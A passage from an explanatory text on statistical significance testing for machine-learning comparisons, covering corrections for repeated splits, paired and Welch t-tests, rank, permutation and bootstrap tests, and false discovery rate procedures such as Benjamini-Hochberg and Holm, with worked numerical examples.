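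Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction for repeated splits in 2003. Fuchs and Kreiss (2026), in *Beyond Differences*, give it in the following form. Let d₁ to d_J be the differences between the two methods on J splits, with mean d̄ and sample variance s². The estimated variance of d̄ is then

s² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)),

the same expression as for scores with a shared error. The value of ρ can't be estimated from the scatter of the differences, because a shared error leaves no trace there. The usual choice is to set ρ/(1 − ρ) to n_test/n_train, the size of the test set divided by that of the training set. This amounts to assuming that ρ equals the fraction of the data used for testing.

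With 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, the added term is 0.25. For five splits, the variance rises from 0.2s² to 0.45s². If the true ρ is 0.2, an uncorrected one-sided t-test on the five differences at a threshold of 0.05 has a false positive rate of about 11%. The correction is proportionally much larger with 30 splits, where the variance rises from 0.033s² to 0.283s² and the standard error becomes 2.9 times as large. No number of splits can reduce the corrected standard error below half the standard deviation of the differences, because they all reuse the same data.

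Fuchs and Kreiss compared ways of estimating how much a treatment, such as a marketing email, raises the chance of an outcome such as a purchase. They used 30 random splits of each real dataset. On the smaller datasets, they applied the usual correction of 0.25. On the larger ones, they trained on only part of the data and estimated ρ from how much the samples overlapped. In a dataset of 14 million records, any two test sets shared only 3.6% of their records and the training sets overlapped even less, so the correction was small. On simulated data, every seed drew a new sample, so ρ was zero and they used an ordinary paired t-test.

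They also found that, for their measure of ranking quality, the choice of test data accounted for a median of 88% of the variance in the differences between methods. On real data, the number of positive outcomes in the test data therefore limited which differences they could detect, and more seeds would have helped little.

The correction is rough because it depends on an assumed correlation. It also doesn't make runs on one dataset equivalent to runs on several. For cross-validation, Williams points to a correlated t-test, which also accounts for overlapping training sets. If there is enough data, using separate training sets avoids the problem.

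### Paired and unpaired tests

Independence between the methods can fail as well, sometimes on purpose. A researcher may give A and B the same data split in each repetition, so that an unusually hard split lowers both scores. If σ_A² and σ_B² are the two methods' variances and Cov(A, B) is the covariance of their scores within a pair, the variance of one paired difference is

Var(B − A) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 Cov(A, B).

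The covariance equals rσ_Aσ_B, where r is the correlation within pairs. For n independent pairs, the variance of the mean difference is (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)/n. Welch's test leaves out the covariance term, so it overstates the noise and misses real improvements when the covariance is positive. When the covariance is negative, the test understates the noise and produces too many false positives.

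A paired t-test accounts for the covariance. It computes the n differences, divides their mean by its standard error (their standard deviation over √n), and uses n − 1 degrees of freedom. If A's best run on dataset 1 were paired with B's worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, the correlation would be −1 and the one-sided p-value 0.066. If the runs were paired best with best, down to worst with worst, the correlation would be +1 and the p-value 0.002. Welch's test gives 0.023 in both cases. The experimental design has to determine the pairs before anyone sees the scores, since otherwise a researcher could choose the pairing that gives the smallest p-value.

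The paired test has only n − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with up to 2(n − 1) for Welch's test, so its t distribution has heavier tails. If the two variances are equal, pairing reduces noise enough to make up for this only when the correlation r between paired runs exceeds roughly 0.47 with three pairs, 0.24 with five and 0.11 with ten.

**Shared splits** usually create a real correlation between the two methods' scores, since a split that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. Fuchs and Kreiss therefore compare their methods by paired differences within each split. By contrast, a single fixed test set used for every run shifts all of a method's scores by a similar amount, so it creates no correlation from one pair to the next.

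Shared seeds are less reliable. If method B has a differently shaped network or draws its random numbers in another order, the same seed gives it unrelated initial weights. Even identical initial weights may not help if small differences grow during training.

The measured correlations vary widely. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, using seeds 42 and 123 for both. The models' scores on individual images had a correlation of 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they didn't, so sharing a seed made no visible difference. They paired runs by seed in eight other comparisons and report correlations between the methods' scores for six of them. Two comparisons of small image classifiers, with ten pairs each, had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44, neither distinguishable from zero. Three comparisons with five pairs each had correlations of −0.51, −0.43 and +0.80.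 With so few pairs, even 0.80 could easily arise by chance.

The clearest positive correlation was between runs that started from the same pretrained model. Across 25 pretrained BERT models, accuracy on the sentiment task after fine-tuning at one learning rate had a correlation of 0.48 with accuracy at another. The shared model's strengths and weaknesses affected both scores.

Whether to analyse runs in pairs depends on what the seed controls. In an early experiment by Mao and colleagues, the seed also selected the 200 test questions, so runs with the same seed were tested on the same questions. In another, they trained two versions of a model on identical saved responses with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. Both designs give a reason to pair the runs. If runs share only a seed number, there is usually no such reason, and Welch's test is the natural choice. If it's unclear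 whether the pairs share anything more, the paired test is safer, because it remains valid whether the correlation within pairs is positive, negative or zero.

### Nine results from three datasets

Miscounting independent runs can change a study's conclusion. In *From Intent to Improvement*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches online collections for training data. To test whether its choices improve models, they wrote one search request each for mathematics, code and medicine, then fine-tuned three language models on the data that each search method found. This gave nine results per method, one for each combination of subject and model. Their system averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for the best alternative.

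They tested the nine differences with a sign-flip test. If two search methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test compares the observed average with the averages under all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/512, or about 0.004, which occurs when all nine differences have the same sign. The four comparisons with other methods gave p-values between 0.004 and 0.020, and all remained significant after a correction for four tests.

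The three models in each subject trained on the same data, so a lucky mathematics request would improve all three of a search method's mathematics results. Treating each subject as one unit leaves three differences and 2³ = 8 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. The p-value is this high even though the new system beat all four alternatives in all three subjects. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.125.

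Chen and colleagues report this regrouping themselves. They also point out that they had no independent training seeds, and they describe the test on nine differences as a consistency check. Three is the more defensible number of units for a claim about search methods, because each method searched only three times. Training more models on the same data would measure those three differences more precisely, but only more search requests would add units. If there were six subjects and the new system did better on all of them, the two-sided p-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

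## How accurate Welch's test is with few runs

Welch's test assumes that runs are independent and that each method's scores are normally distributed. The average of many runs is close to normal even if single runs aren't, but the average of three or five may not be. With two to ten runs per method, the test works well for roughly normal scores, though it is slightly conservative with two or three runs. It can be very inaccurate when only one method occasionally has a much better or much worse run.

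### Normal scores

The false positive rate can be calculated exactly when scores are normal and the true variances are equal. With n runs per method, t then has 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom, whatever the ratio of the two sample variances. Welch's formula usually gives fewer, which makes the critical value of t larger than necessary. The table gives the resulting false positive rates for a one-sided test.

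| Runs per method | Rate at a threshold of 0.05 | Rate at a threshold of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.0009 |

If B's standard deviation is twice A's, the rates with five runs are 0.049 and 0.0010, almost exactly as intended. So the approximation used to calculate the degrees of freedom causes little error here.

### Skewed and two-peaked scores

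Colas and colleagues tested how much the shape of the score distribution affects the false-positive rate. They drew scores from a normal distribution, a log-normal one (mostly moderate scores and a few very high ones) and a bimodal one with two equal peaks. In some simulations, one method had twice the standard deviation of the other. Both methods had the same true mean, or the same true median for rank tests, so every rejection was a false positive. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times with a two-sided threshold of 0.05. The table summarises their results for Welch's test and the Mann-Whitney test, a rank test explained below.

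| Scores compared | Welch's test | Mann-Whitney test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two normal, equal or doubled SD | Close to 0.05 | Close to 0.05 |
| Two bimodal, doubled SD | Somewhat above 0.05 below ten runs | Above 0.10 at every sample size |
| Two log-normal, doubled SD | About 0.07, even with 50 runs | At most 0.05 above ten runs |
| Normal and log-normal, equal SD | Above 0.05 | Very high, and rising with more runs |
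| Normal and log-normal with doubled SD | About 0.10, even with many runs | Very high |

They also ran two reinforcement-learning methods, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on a simulated running task and drew samples from the real scores. False positives rose only for a t-test on ranks, and only slightly. They recommend Welch's test overall, with a stricter threshold such as 0.01 when the scores may not be normally distributed.

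These are two-sided rates, and skewness affects the two directions differently. Suppose A scores about 80. B usually scores about 81, but each run has a 10% chance of failing and scoring about 71, so B's true mean is also 80. Scores vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that five runs of B include no failure is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. When that happens, B's average is about 81 and its sample variance is small, so the difference is usually significant in B's favor. At a threshold of 0.05, the one-sided false positive rate is about 52% with five runs and about 35% with ten.

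If A had the occasional failures instead, false wins for B would be rare. Occasional very high scores for A would make false wins for B more common, just as occasional failures for B do, because a small sample would usually miss them. A one-sided test's false-positive rate can therefore be much lower or much higher than the two-sided figures suggest.

Someone who can rerun a failed training and keep the better model may well prefer B in this example. That preference would be based on B's typical run, or on the best of several runs, rather than on its mean.

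### When both methods have the same shape

If both methods have the same skewed distribution and the same number of runs, the skewness largely cancels in the difference of means. Knopov and Shvai mostly checked this case. They used Welch tests to establish equivalence, meaning that two methods differ by less than a chosen margin. This requires two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and both must reject.

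One study simulated run-to-run effects from a strongly skewed exponential distribution and a heavy-tailed t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, with 2, 3, 5 and 12 runs per method. When the true difference lay exactly at the edge of the equivalence margin, the procedure wrongly declared equivalence at most 5.3% of the time. The study also drew samples from 1,000 real trainings of a small image classifier, whose accuracies had a long tail of poor runs, and the highest error rate there was 5.5%.

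This is encouraging for a comparison between two similar training recipes, but it doesn't establish how a one-sided test for improvement behaves. Both groups of real runs came from the same pool, so neither method had a longer tail of failures. Requiring both tests to reject also keeps the error rate down, because the procedure then seldom declares equivalence when the scores are noisy compared with the margin.

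It's worth plotting every score before relying on the test. Five points can't establish that a distribution is normal, but they may show that one of B's runs collapsed. Seeing no collapse is weaker evidence that B doesn't collapse, since five runs have a 77% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

### The dispute over Welch as the default

Statisticians disagree about whether Welch's test should be the default. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017), in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, argue that it should, because equal variances are rare and Welch's test loses little compared with Student's when variances are equal. They also advise against using a test of equal variances to choose between the two, because it often leads to the wrong choice. They published a correction to the article in 2022.

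In *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, a message to R users, Curtis (2024) suggested generally using Student's test instead of Welch's. While looking for rare gene variants associated with psoriasis, he found that Welch's test gave too many false positives, and sometimes extremely small p-values, when the groups differed in size and the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events.

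Suppose, for example, that one group has 1,000 observations and the other has 10, and both follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.1. There is a 0.37 probability that all ten observations in the smaller group are zero. That group's sample variance is then zero, so Welch's test treats its mean as known exactly. The larger group has a mean of about 0.1 and a standard error of about 0.01, which gives t = 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. Student's test pools the variances and gives a t of about 1.

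De Winter (2025), in *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, reports a similar problem. In his simulations, Welch's test kept close to its intended false positive rate when scores were normally distributed, even with unequal variances and group sizes, but not when scores were skewed and group sizes were unequal. He also doubts that two groups often have equal means but different variances, because in real data a difference in means usually comes with differences in variance and skewness. He suggests comparing whole distributions instead, for example with the Anderson-Darling test. A difference between distributions wouldn't show that B has the higher mean, though, because B's scores could differ from A's only in being more variable.

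When the methods have equal numbers of runs, the two tests differ only in their degrees of freedom, and Welch's test never has more than Student's. At the usual thresholds, any false positive from Welch's test is therefore also a false positive from Student's, so neither objection is a reason to prefer Student's test.

Even with equal numbers of runs, both Student's test and Welch's test can give too many false positives when scores are skewed and variances are unequal. Zimmerman, in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, found that with skewed scores, unequal variances substantially raise the false positive rates of Student's test and the Mann-Whitney test, even when group sizes are equal. Welch's test removes only part of this error. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for laboratory researchers, also warns that switching to Welch's test does not solve the problem of skewness.

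Student's test has more power than Welch's with very few runs. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, with normal scores, equal variances and a true standardised difference of 2, Student's test detected the difference 22% of the time with two runs per method, and Welch's test 11%. The figures were 47% and 37% with three runs, and 79% and 77% with five. Welch's test is therefore a sensible default from about five runs per method, provided both methods have the same number. With two or three runs, Student's extra power depends on the variances being equal, and there are too few runs to check that.

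### Rank tests

The **Mann-Whitney test** uses only the order of the scores. It compares every run of B with every run of A and counts how often B's score is higher. If both methods have the same distribution, every way of dividing the ranks between them is equally likely.

With three runs each of A and B, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six ranks belong to B. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, when every run of B beats every run of A. With two runs each the minimum is 1/6, with four it is 1/70, and with five it is 1/252, or about 0.004. So with three runs each, the test can barely reach significance on one dataset, and it can't reach 0.01 however large the improvement is.

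On dataset 1 of the running example, B wins 21 of the 25 comparisons and ties two. The exact one-sided p-value is 8/252, or 0.032, compared with 0.023 from Welch's test.

A rank test doesn't compare means. In the example with occasional failures, A and B have equal means, but B beats A in most pairs of runs, so the test will often find B better. That may be right if the question is which method usually wins. When the two distributions have different shapes, more runs make such a result more likely, which is why some rates in the simulations rose with the sample size.

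### Permutation tests

A **permutation test** also reassigns the labels A and B in every possible way, but it compares the means of the resulting groups. On dataset 1, B's advantage is at least as large as the observed one in 7 of the 252 assignments, so p is 7/252, or 0.028. The smallest possible p-values are the same as for the Mann-Whitney test.

The permutation test is exact if the two methods have identical score distributions, but not if only their means are equal. Suppose A always scores 80 and B's scores are normal with mean 80. With three runs of each method, all of B's scores exceed 80 with probability 1/8, and the one-sided p-value is then 0.05. If that counts as significant, the false positive rate is 12.5% for both the permutation test and the Mann-Whitney test. With five runs, it is 6.3% for the permutation test and 3.1% for the Mann-Whitney test. Welch's test has a false positive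 rate of exactly 5% in both cases, because it reduces to a one-sample t-test of B's scores against 80.

Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but some of their evidence seems to result from how they implemented the test. With two runs per method and a true standardised difference of 0.5, their permutation test rejected the null hypothesis 30% of the time. An exact two-sided test could not have rejected it at the 0.05 level, because the smallest possible p-value with two runs per method is 1/3. With so few runs, one can easily list every assignment of the labels instead of sampling them at random, and the p-value calculation must count the observed assignment.

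### Bootstrap tests

A **bootstrap test** resamples each method's runs and checks whether the resulting interval for the difference contains zero. It treats the observed runs as the whole distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few.

With two runs per method, the usual 95% interval extends from the smallest difference between a run of B and a run of A to the largest. Knopov and Shvai point out that it contains zero only if the two methods' ranges overlap. If both methods have the same distribution, their ranges don't overlap in one experiment out of three, and the interval wrongly excludes zero.

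The problem shrinks slowly with more runs. With five normally distributed scores per method, the bootstrap understates the variance by a fifth and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that variance. A one-sided bootstrap test at 0.05 rejects when t exceeds about 1.47 instead of 1.86, which gives a false positive rate of about 9%. Colas and colleagues found in simulations that the false positive rate came down only above about 40 runs, and they advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50.

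### A paired protocol for three seeds

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a stricter procedure for small improvements. The researcher trains both methods with the same seeds and takes the difference for each seed. They may claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the mean difference, adjusted for bias and skewness, lies entirely above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05.

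Du tried the protocol with three seeds on two image tasks and a news-classification task. On the news task, two changes to training raised accuracy by 0.64 and 1.03 percentage points. Welch's test gave two-sided p-values of 0.03 and 0.003, while the sign-flip test gave 0.24 for both. The protocol accepted no improvement on any task.

The protocol could not have accepted anything with three seeds, because a two-sided sign-flip test on three differences can't give a p-value below 0.25. (Du estimated the p-values from random sign flips, so some came out slightly lower.) With five seeds, the lowest possible p-value is still 2/32, or 0.063, so the protocol needs at least six.

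The experiment doesn't establish Du's conclusion that Welch's test is too optimistic. In the comparisons meant to have no improvement, the two models were identical and used the same seeds, so every difference was exactly zero and no test could produce a false positive. The gains on the news task may well be real.

Dropping the sign-flip condition would make the protocol too lenient. The bootstrap interval can't extend beyond the smallest and largest of the three differences, so it lies above zero whenever all three are positive. For two equally good methods, that happens about one time in eight.

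### Ceilings, ties and zero variance

Many scores have an upper limit, such as 100% accuracy or the best known solution to an optimisation problem. As a method approaches the limit, its good runs bunch together near it, while its bad runs can still fall well below. The scores become less variable and more skewed, usually more so for the better method. The two methods' scores then have unequal variances and different shapes, a combination that makes Welch's test less accurate.

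Šimkovic, Träuble and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated many such distributions. Bias and uncertainty generally increased as scores moved closer to a limit. Transforming the scores often helped if the transformation suited the distribution, and rank tests did best when scores could take only a few values. A common transformation for accuracy is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct. It stretches the scale near the limit, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. The logit is undefined at 100%, and a test on transformed scores no longer compares mean accuracies.

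Ties are common when the test set is small or the scores are rounded. They are a problem for Welch's test only if they make a sample variance much too small. For the Mann-Whitney test, SciPy's `mannwhitneyu` switches by default from exact p-values to a normal approximation when there are ties. If all three runs of A score 0 and all three runs of B score 1, it returns a one-sided p-value of 0.023 instead of the exact 0.05.

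When a method's sample variance is zero, Welch's test treats its mean as known exactly. This is correct for a deterministic baseline, but not for a random method that happens to give the same score in every run, because its true variance is unknown. For example, five perfect runs of B are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, since a method that fails that often has a 5% chance of five successes in a row.

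If both sample variances are zero, the standard error is zero and t is undefined or infinite. SciPy's `ttest_ind` then returns a p-value of 0 if the means differ and NaN if they are equal, while R stops with an error. A p-value of 0 stays significant after any correction. When each run either succeeds or fails, an exact test on the number of successes is safer. If one method succeeds in all five runs and the other fails in all five, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/252.

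### Very small p-values

Correcting for many datasets may require p-values far below 0.05. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so 50 datasets would require p-values of 0.001 or less. A test can have an acceptable false positive rate at a threshold of 0.05 and still produce far too many false positives at 0.001.

In a search, each run may either reach the best known solution and score 1, or get stuck and score 0. Suppose methods A and B both succeed half the time and have three runs each. At a threshold of 0.05, Welch's test finds B better only when all three of B's runs succeed and all three of A's fail. The probability of that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the false positive rate is below the threshold. But the p-value in that case is 0, so the false positive rate is still 0.016 at a threshold of 0.001, which is about sixteen times too high.

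The earlier example with occasional failures has the same problem. With five runs, its false positive rate is about ten times the intended rate at a threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.001, it is about 9%, or ninety times the intended rate. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but the actual rate can exceed the intended rate by a larger factor.

The simulations described above can't detect such errors, because with 1,000 repetitions a perfectly accurate test would produce only one false positive on average at a threshold of 0.001. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 repetitions.

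Large-scale testing in biology has the same difficulty. *p-Value Histograms*, a guide to checking thousands of tests at once, gives an example with 10,000 t-tests, each comparing two groups of three observations. All the data came from one exponential distribution, so the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they weren't. With 30 observations per group, the histogram looked flat. A flat histogram is still weak evidence that the smallest p-values are accurate, because only about ten of 10,000 should fall below 0.001.

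With five runs per method, a test that uses only the order of the scores can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/252, or about 0.004. Any smaller p-value from Welch's test depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores and on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. Welch's p-value on dataset 2 of the running example is 0.001, so it depends partly on that assumption. If a conclusion depends on such a p-value, the researcher should look at the individual scores and, if possible, run both methods more times.

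## The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across many datasets

Welch's test gives one p-value per dataset, so a researcher with ten datasets has to decide which of the ten p-values count as wins. The strictest corrections control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false win across all the tests. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced a more lenient alternative in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* and proved that it works when the tests are independent.

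### The false discovery rate

Suppose that a procedure declares R wins and that V of them are false. The false share is V/R, and Benjamini and Hochberg count it as zero when there are no wins. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this share:

FDR = E[V/R], with V/R = 0 when R = 0.

V is unknown in a real study, so researchers can't compute what share of their list is false. The expectation is the average of that share over hypothetical repetitions of the whole study, with new runs on the same datasets.

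If B is no better than A on any dataset, every declared win is false. The proportion of false wins is then 1 whenever the procedure declares a win, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. If B is better on some datasets, any false win is usually declared alongside real ones, so the FDR can be much lower than the family-wise error rate, though it is never higher.

The definition needs the zero for empty lists. Benjamini and Hochberg also considered averaging only over studies that declare at least one win. But when B is not better on any dataset, every declared win is false, so that average is 1 and no procedure can keep it below 0.05.

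### The procedure on ten datasets

The procedure takes m p-values and a level q, which the researcher chooses in advance:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them p(1) to p(m).
2. Find the largest rank i for which p(i) ≤ iq/m.
3. Reject the null hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. If no rank qualifies, reject none.

The table shows a worked example with one-sided p-values for ten new invented datasets. With q = 0.05, the line iq/m is 0.005 times the rank. The last two columns are for Holm's procedure and adjusted p-values, both explained below.

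| Rank | p-value | Line iq/m | Holm's limit | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.0056 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.0155 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.0071 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0100 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.171 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | 0.0167 | 0.475 |
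| 9 | 0.71 | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.789 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.050 | 0.0500 | 0.960 |

Six p-values are below 0.05, so uncorrected testing would give six wins. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives five, because the fifth-smallest p-value (0.024) is the largest one at or below its threshold (0.025). The third-smallest, 0.0155, is above its own threshold of 0.015 but still counts as a win, because the procedure rejects every null hypothesis up to the highest rank that passes. With two-sided tests on the same scores, the procedure would give only two wins.

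Benjamini and Hochberg give a second description of the procedure that makes this less odd. If all ten tests used one threshold t, the expected number of false wins would be at most 10t. Dividing 10t by the number of wins gives a rough upper estimate of the false share:

- t = 0.0155 gives three wins and an estimate of 0.155/3 = 5.2%;
- t = 0.016 gives four wins and an estimate of 0.16/4 = 4.0%;
- t = 0.024 gives five wins and an estimate of 0.24/5 = 4.8%;
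- t = 0.041 gives six wins and an estimate of 0.41/6 = 6.8%.

The procedure picks the threshold with the most wins among those whose estimated proportion of false wins is at most q. Raising the threshold from 0.0155 to 0.016 adds one win but almost no expected false wins.

Whether a dataset counts as a win therefore depends on the other datasets' p-values. If the fourth and fifth p-values had been 0.021 and 0.026, there would have been two wins instead of five, and the third dataset would no longer have counted as a win even though its scores were the same.

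In the running example from the first section, the procedure keeps three of the five uncorrected wins, those on datasets 2, 3 and 4. It drops the win on dataset 1, where B has its largest gain (4 points), because its p-value of 0.023 ranks fourth and exceeds the threshold for that rank, 0.020.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most q/m, here 0.005. A true null hypothesis has at most a q/m chance of producing a p-value that small. Adding these chances over all the true nulls gives at most q, so the correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below q, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. In the worked example, the correction leaves two wins.

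Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with q/m, the next with q/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. In the example, 0.003 is below its limit of 0.0056 and 0.0155 is above its limit of 0.0063, so Holm also leaves two wins. To see why this controls the family-wise error rate, let m₀ be the number of true null hypotheses. When the procedure reaches the first true null, it has rejected at most m − m₀ others, so the limit is at most q/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true nulls has a p-value that small is at most q.

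Like Bonferroni, Holm's procedure needs no assumption about dependence among the p-values, and it never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni. So there is little reason to use Bonferroni for a list of p-values, except that it is easy to do by hand.

Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's limits but starts from the largest p-value. When it reaches one that passes, it rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. It never rejects fewer hypotheses than Holm's, as *A minimally adaptive Support Line procedure* (2026) notes, but its guarantee requires a form of positive dependence between the tests. It also finds two wins here. Relative to Benjamini-Hochberg's limits, Holm's are strictest in the middle of the list. At rank 5, Holm and Hochberg allow 0.0083 and Benjamini-Hochberg allows 0.025.

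### Adjusted p-values

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with q. The adjusted p-value is the smallest level at which the procedure would still reject that hypothesis:

adjusted p(i) = the smallest value of m·p(j)/j over all ranks j ≥ i.

The easiest way to compute the adjusted p-values is to work up from the bottom of the table. Whenever a value exceeds the one below it, the value below replaces it. Rank 10 has 10 × 0.96/10 = 0.96, and rank 9 has 10 × 0.71/9 = 0.789. Rank 3 has 10 × 0.0155/3 = 0.052, but rank 4 has 0.040, so rank 3 gets 0.040 as well. This is why the third dataset above was significant despite missing its own threshold.

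An adjusted p-value of 0.048 means the dataset would stay on the list for any q of 0.048 or more. It is not the probability that this win is false. Adjusted p-values also depend on which tests went into the calculation, so a paper should report the raw p-values too, so that readers who would group the tests differently can redo the correction.

`scipy.stats.false_discovery_control(p)` returns the adjusted p-values in the original order. If a dataset has no p-value because its scores are identical, entering 1 for it keeps m at ten. Omitting it would reduce m to nine and loosen the thresholds for the remaining datasets.

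### Why the procedure works

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) collects short proofs, including one that needs only a single trick. For a dataset k on which the null hypothesis is true, let R_k be the number of wins the procedure would declare if k's p-value were 0.

In the worked example, let k be the dataset with the p-value of 0.041. If this p-value were 0, the sixth-smallest p-value would be 0.024, which is below its threshold of 0.030, and the procedure would declare six wins. So R_k is 6, and k would have been a win with any p-value up to 6 × 0.005 = 0.030. In general, the procedure declares k a win exactly when its p-value is at most qR_k/m, and the total number of wins is then R_k.

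R_k depends only on the other datasets. If the tests are independent, k's p-value therefore carries no information about R_k, and the chance that it falls below qR_k/m is qR_k/m. When it does, k contributes 1/R_k to the false share. Its expected contribution is

(qR_k/m) × (1/R_k) = q/m.

R_k cancels. Adding up the m₀ datasets on which the null hypothesis is true gives

FDR = q × m₀/m.

If B is truly better on five of the ten datasets, the FDR at q = 0.05 is 2.5%. The size of the five real improvements doesn't change this, because it affects the calculation only through R_k.

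The equality requires that a true null's p-value be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a one-sided test, this holds when the two means are equal. If B is worse than A, small p-values are rarer and the FDR is lower. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves the corresponding upper bound for this case and for tests with only a few possible p-values, such as rank tests on five runs.

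### What the guarantee means for five wins

A 5% limit on the FDR doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of these five wins are false. Any number of them from 0 to 5 could be false, and even one false win would be 20% of the total.

Suppose B has advantages on five datasets so large that the tests always detect them, and no advantage on the other five. With independent tests, the FDR at q = 0.05 is exactly 2.5%. About 86% of such studies contain no false win. In the other 14% or so, at least one in six declared wins is false. Holm's procedure would declare a false win in only about 5% of the same studies.

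If B were no better on any dataset, the share of reported wins that are false would be 0 in 95% of studies and 1 in the rest. A reader can't tell from a list of wins which kind of study produced it.

The guarantee also covers only the whole list. If someone reports only the two wins on medical images out of the five, the expected share of false wins among those two could be much higher than 5%. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes methods that give a lower bound on the number of real effects in every subset of the tests. With high probability, all of these bounds hold at once, so the researcher can choose a subset after seeing the data.

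### Separate recommendations or a single winner

Benjamini and Hochberg use medical examples to explain when limiting the FDR is appropriate. In one, researchers compare two treatments in many subgroups of patients and make a separate recommendation for each subgroup. A wrong recommendation for one subgroup doesn't make the others wrong, so a small share of mistakes is acceptable in exchange for finding more real differences. The same reasoning applies to comparing two machine-learning methods on ten datasets so that users can choose a method for each dataset.

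In another example, several new treatments are compared with a standard one, and doctors will adopt one of those that beat it. One false win is enough to make that decision wrong, so Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the family-wise error rate. Similarly, a machine-learning laboratory might test six variants of B against A and deploy one. Holm's procedure suits that choice better than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does, though an FDR-controlled list would suit a laboratory that planned to study all the promising variants further.

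Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, which compared 15 kinds of cardiac and other events. Nine p-values were below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction leaves three significant results, one on allergic reactions and two on bleeding. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adds a fourth, a lower death rate, because its p-value of 0.0095 is below the threshold of 0.013. Benjamini and Hochberg conclude that the trial's claim about deaths now has adequate support. But a doctor who cares mainly about deaths is relying on the result with the weakest evidence of the four. The procedure limits the average share of false results in the whole list, which gives little support to that single claim.

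### Choosing the family

The family is the set of tests corrected together. It is rarely obvious which tests belong in it, because a study may compare B with three baselines on ten datasets using two metrics, and then remove B's components one at a time (an ablation study). A sensible rule is to group the tests whose significant results will be reported as one list of findings, and to fix the family before seeing any p-values.

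The choice can change the result in either direction. If the researcher in the worked example drops the three datasets with the largest p-values as "uninformative", seven tests remain, the line at rank 6 rises to 0.043, and the p-value of 0.041 becomes a sixth win. Adding 13 ablation tests with p-values near zero would have the same effect, because they raise the rank of every other p-value. Such tests are easy to produce, since removing a vital component from B is bound to hurt it. Adding ten comparisons in which B shows no advantage would cut the original five wins to two.

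Some studies check how much it matters which tests are corrected together. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, trained networks on sound and video to test whether it helps to connect each artificial neuron to related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, instead of random ones. They ran 39 two-sided Welch tests with ten seeds per condition and corrected them all together by Benjamini-Hochberg, which left 25 significant. Three of the tests were repeats, because the same comparison bore on more than one question. They got the same 25 results when they corrected only the 36 different tests, and when they corrected within six families, one per scientific question, which they had defined before running the pooled analysis.

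This agreement is reassuring about their conclusions, but with other data the choice of family could change the results. Their pooled family included both large effects, which tend to make the correction more lenient for the other tests, and control comparisons meant to show no difference, which tend to make it stricter.

Corrections for the family-wise error rate are usually more sensitive to pooling than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a study of children exposed to low levels of lead, with 35 outcomes in three groups. Hochberg's procedure found six significant outcomes when applied to each group separately and only two when applied to all 35. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found nine either way. They note that controlling the FDR separately in several families also controls it overall, provided the families are large and don't consist only of true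 nulls. Very small families are an exception, since splitting 30 tests into 30 families of one leaves every test uncorrected.

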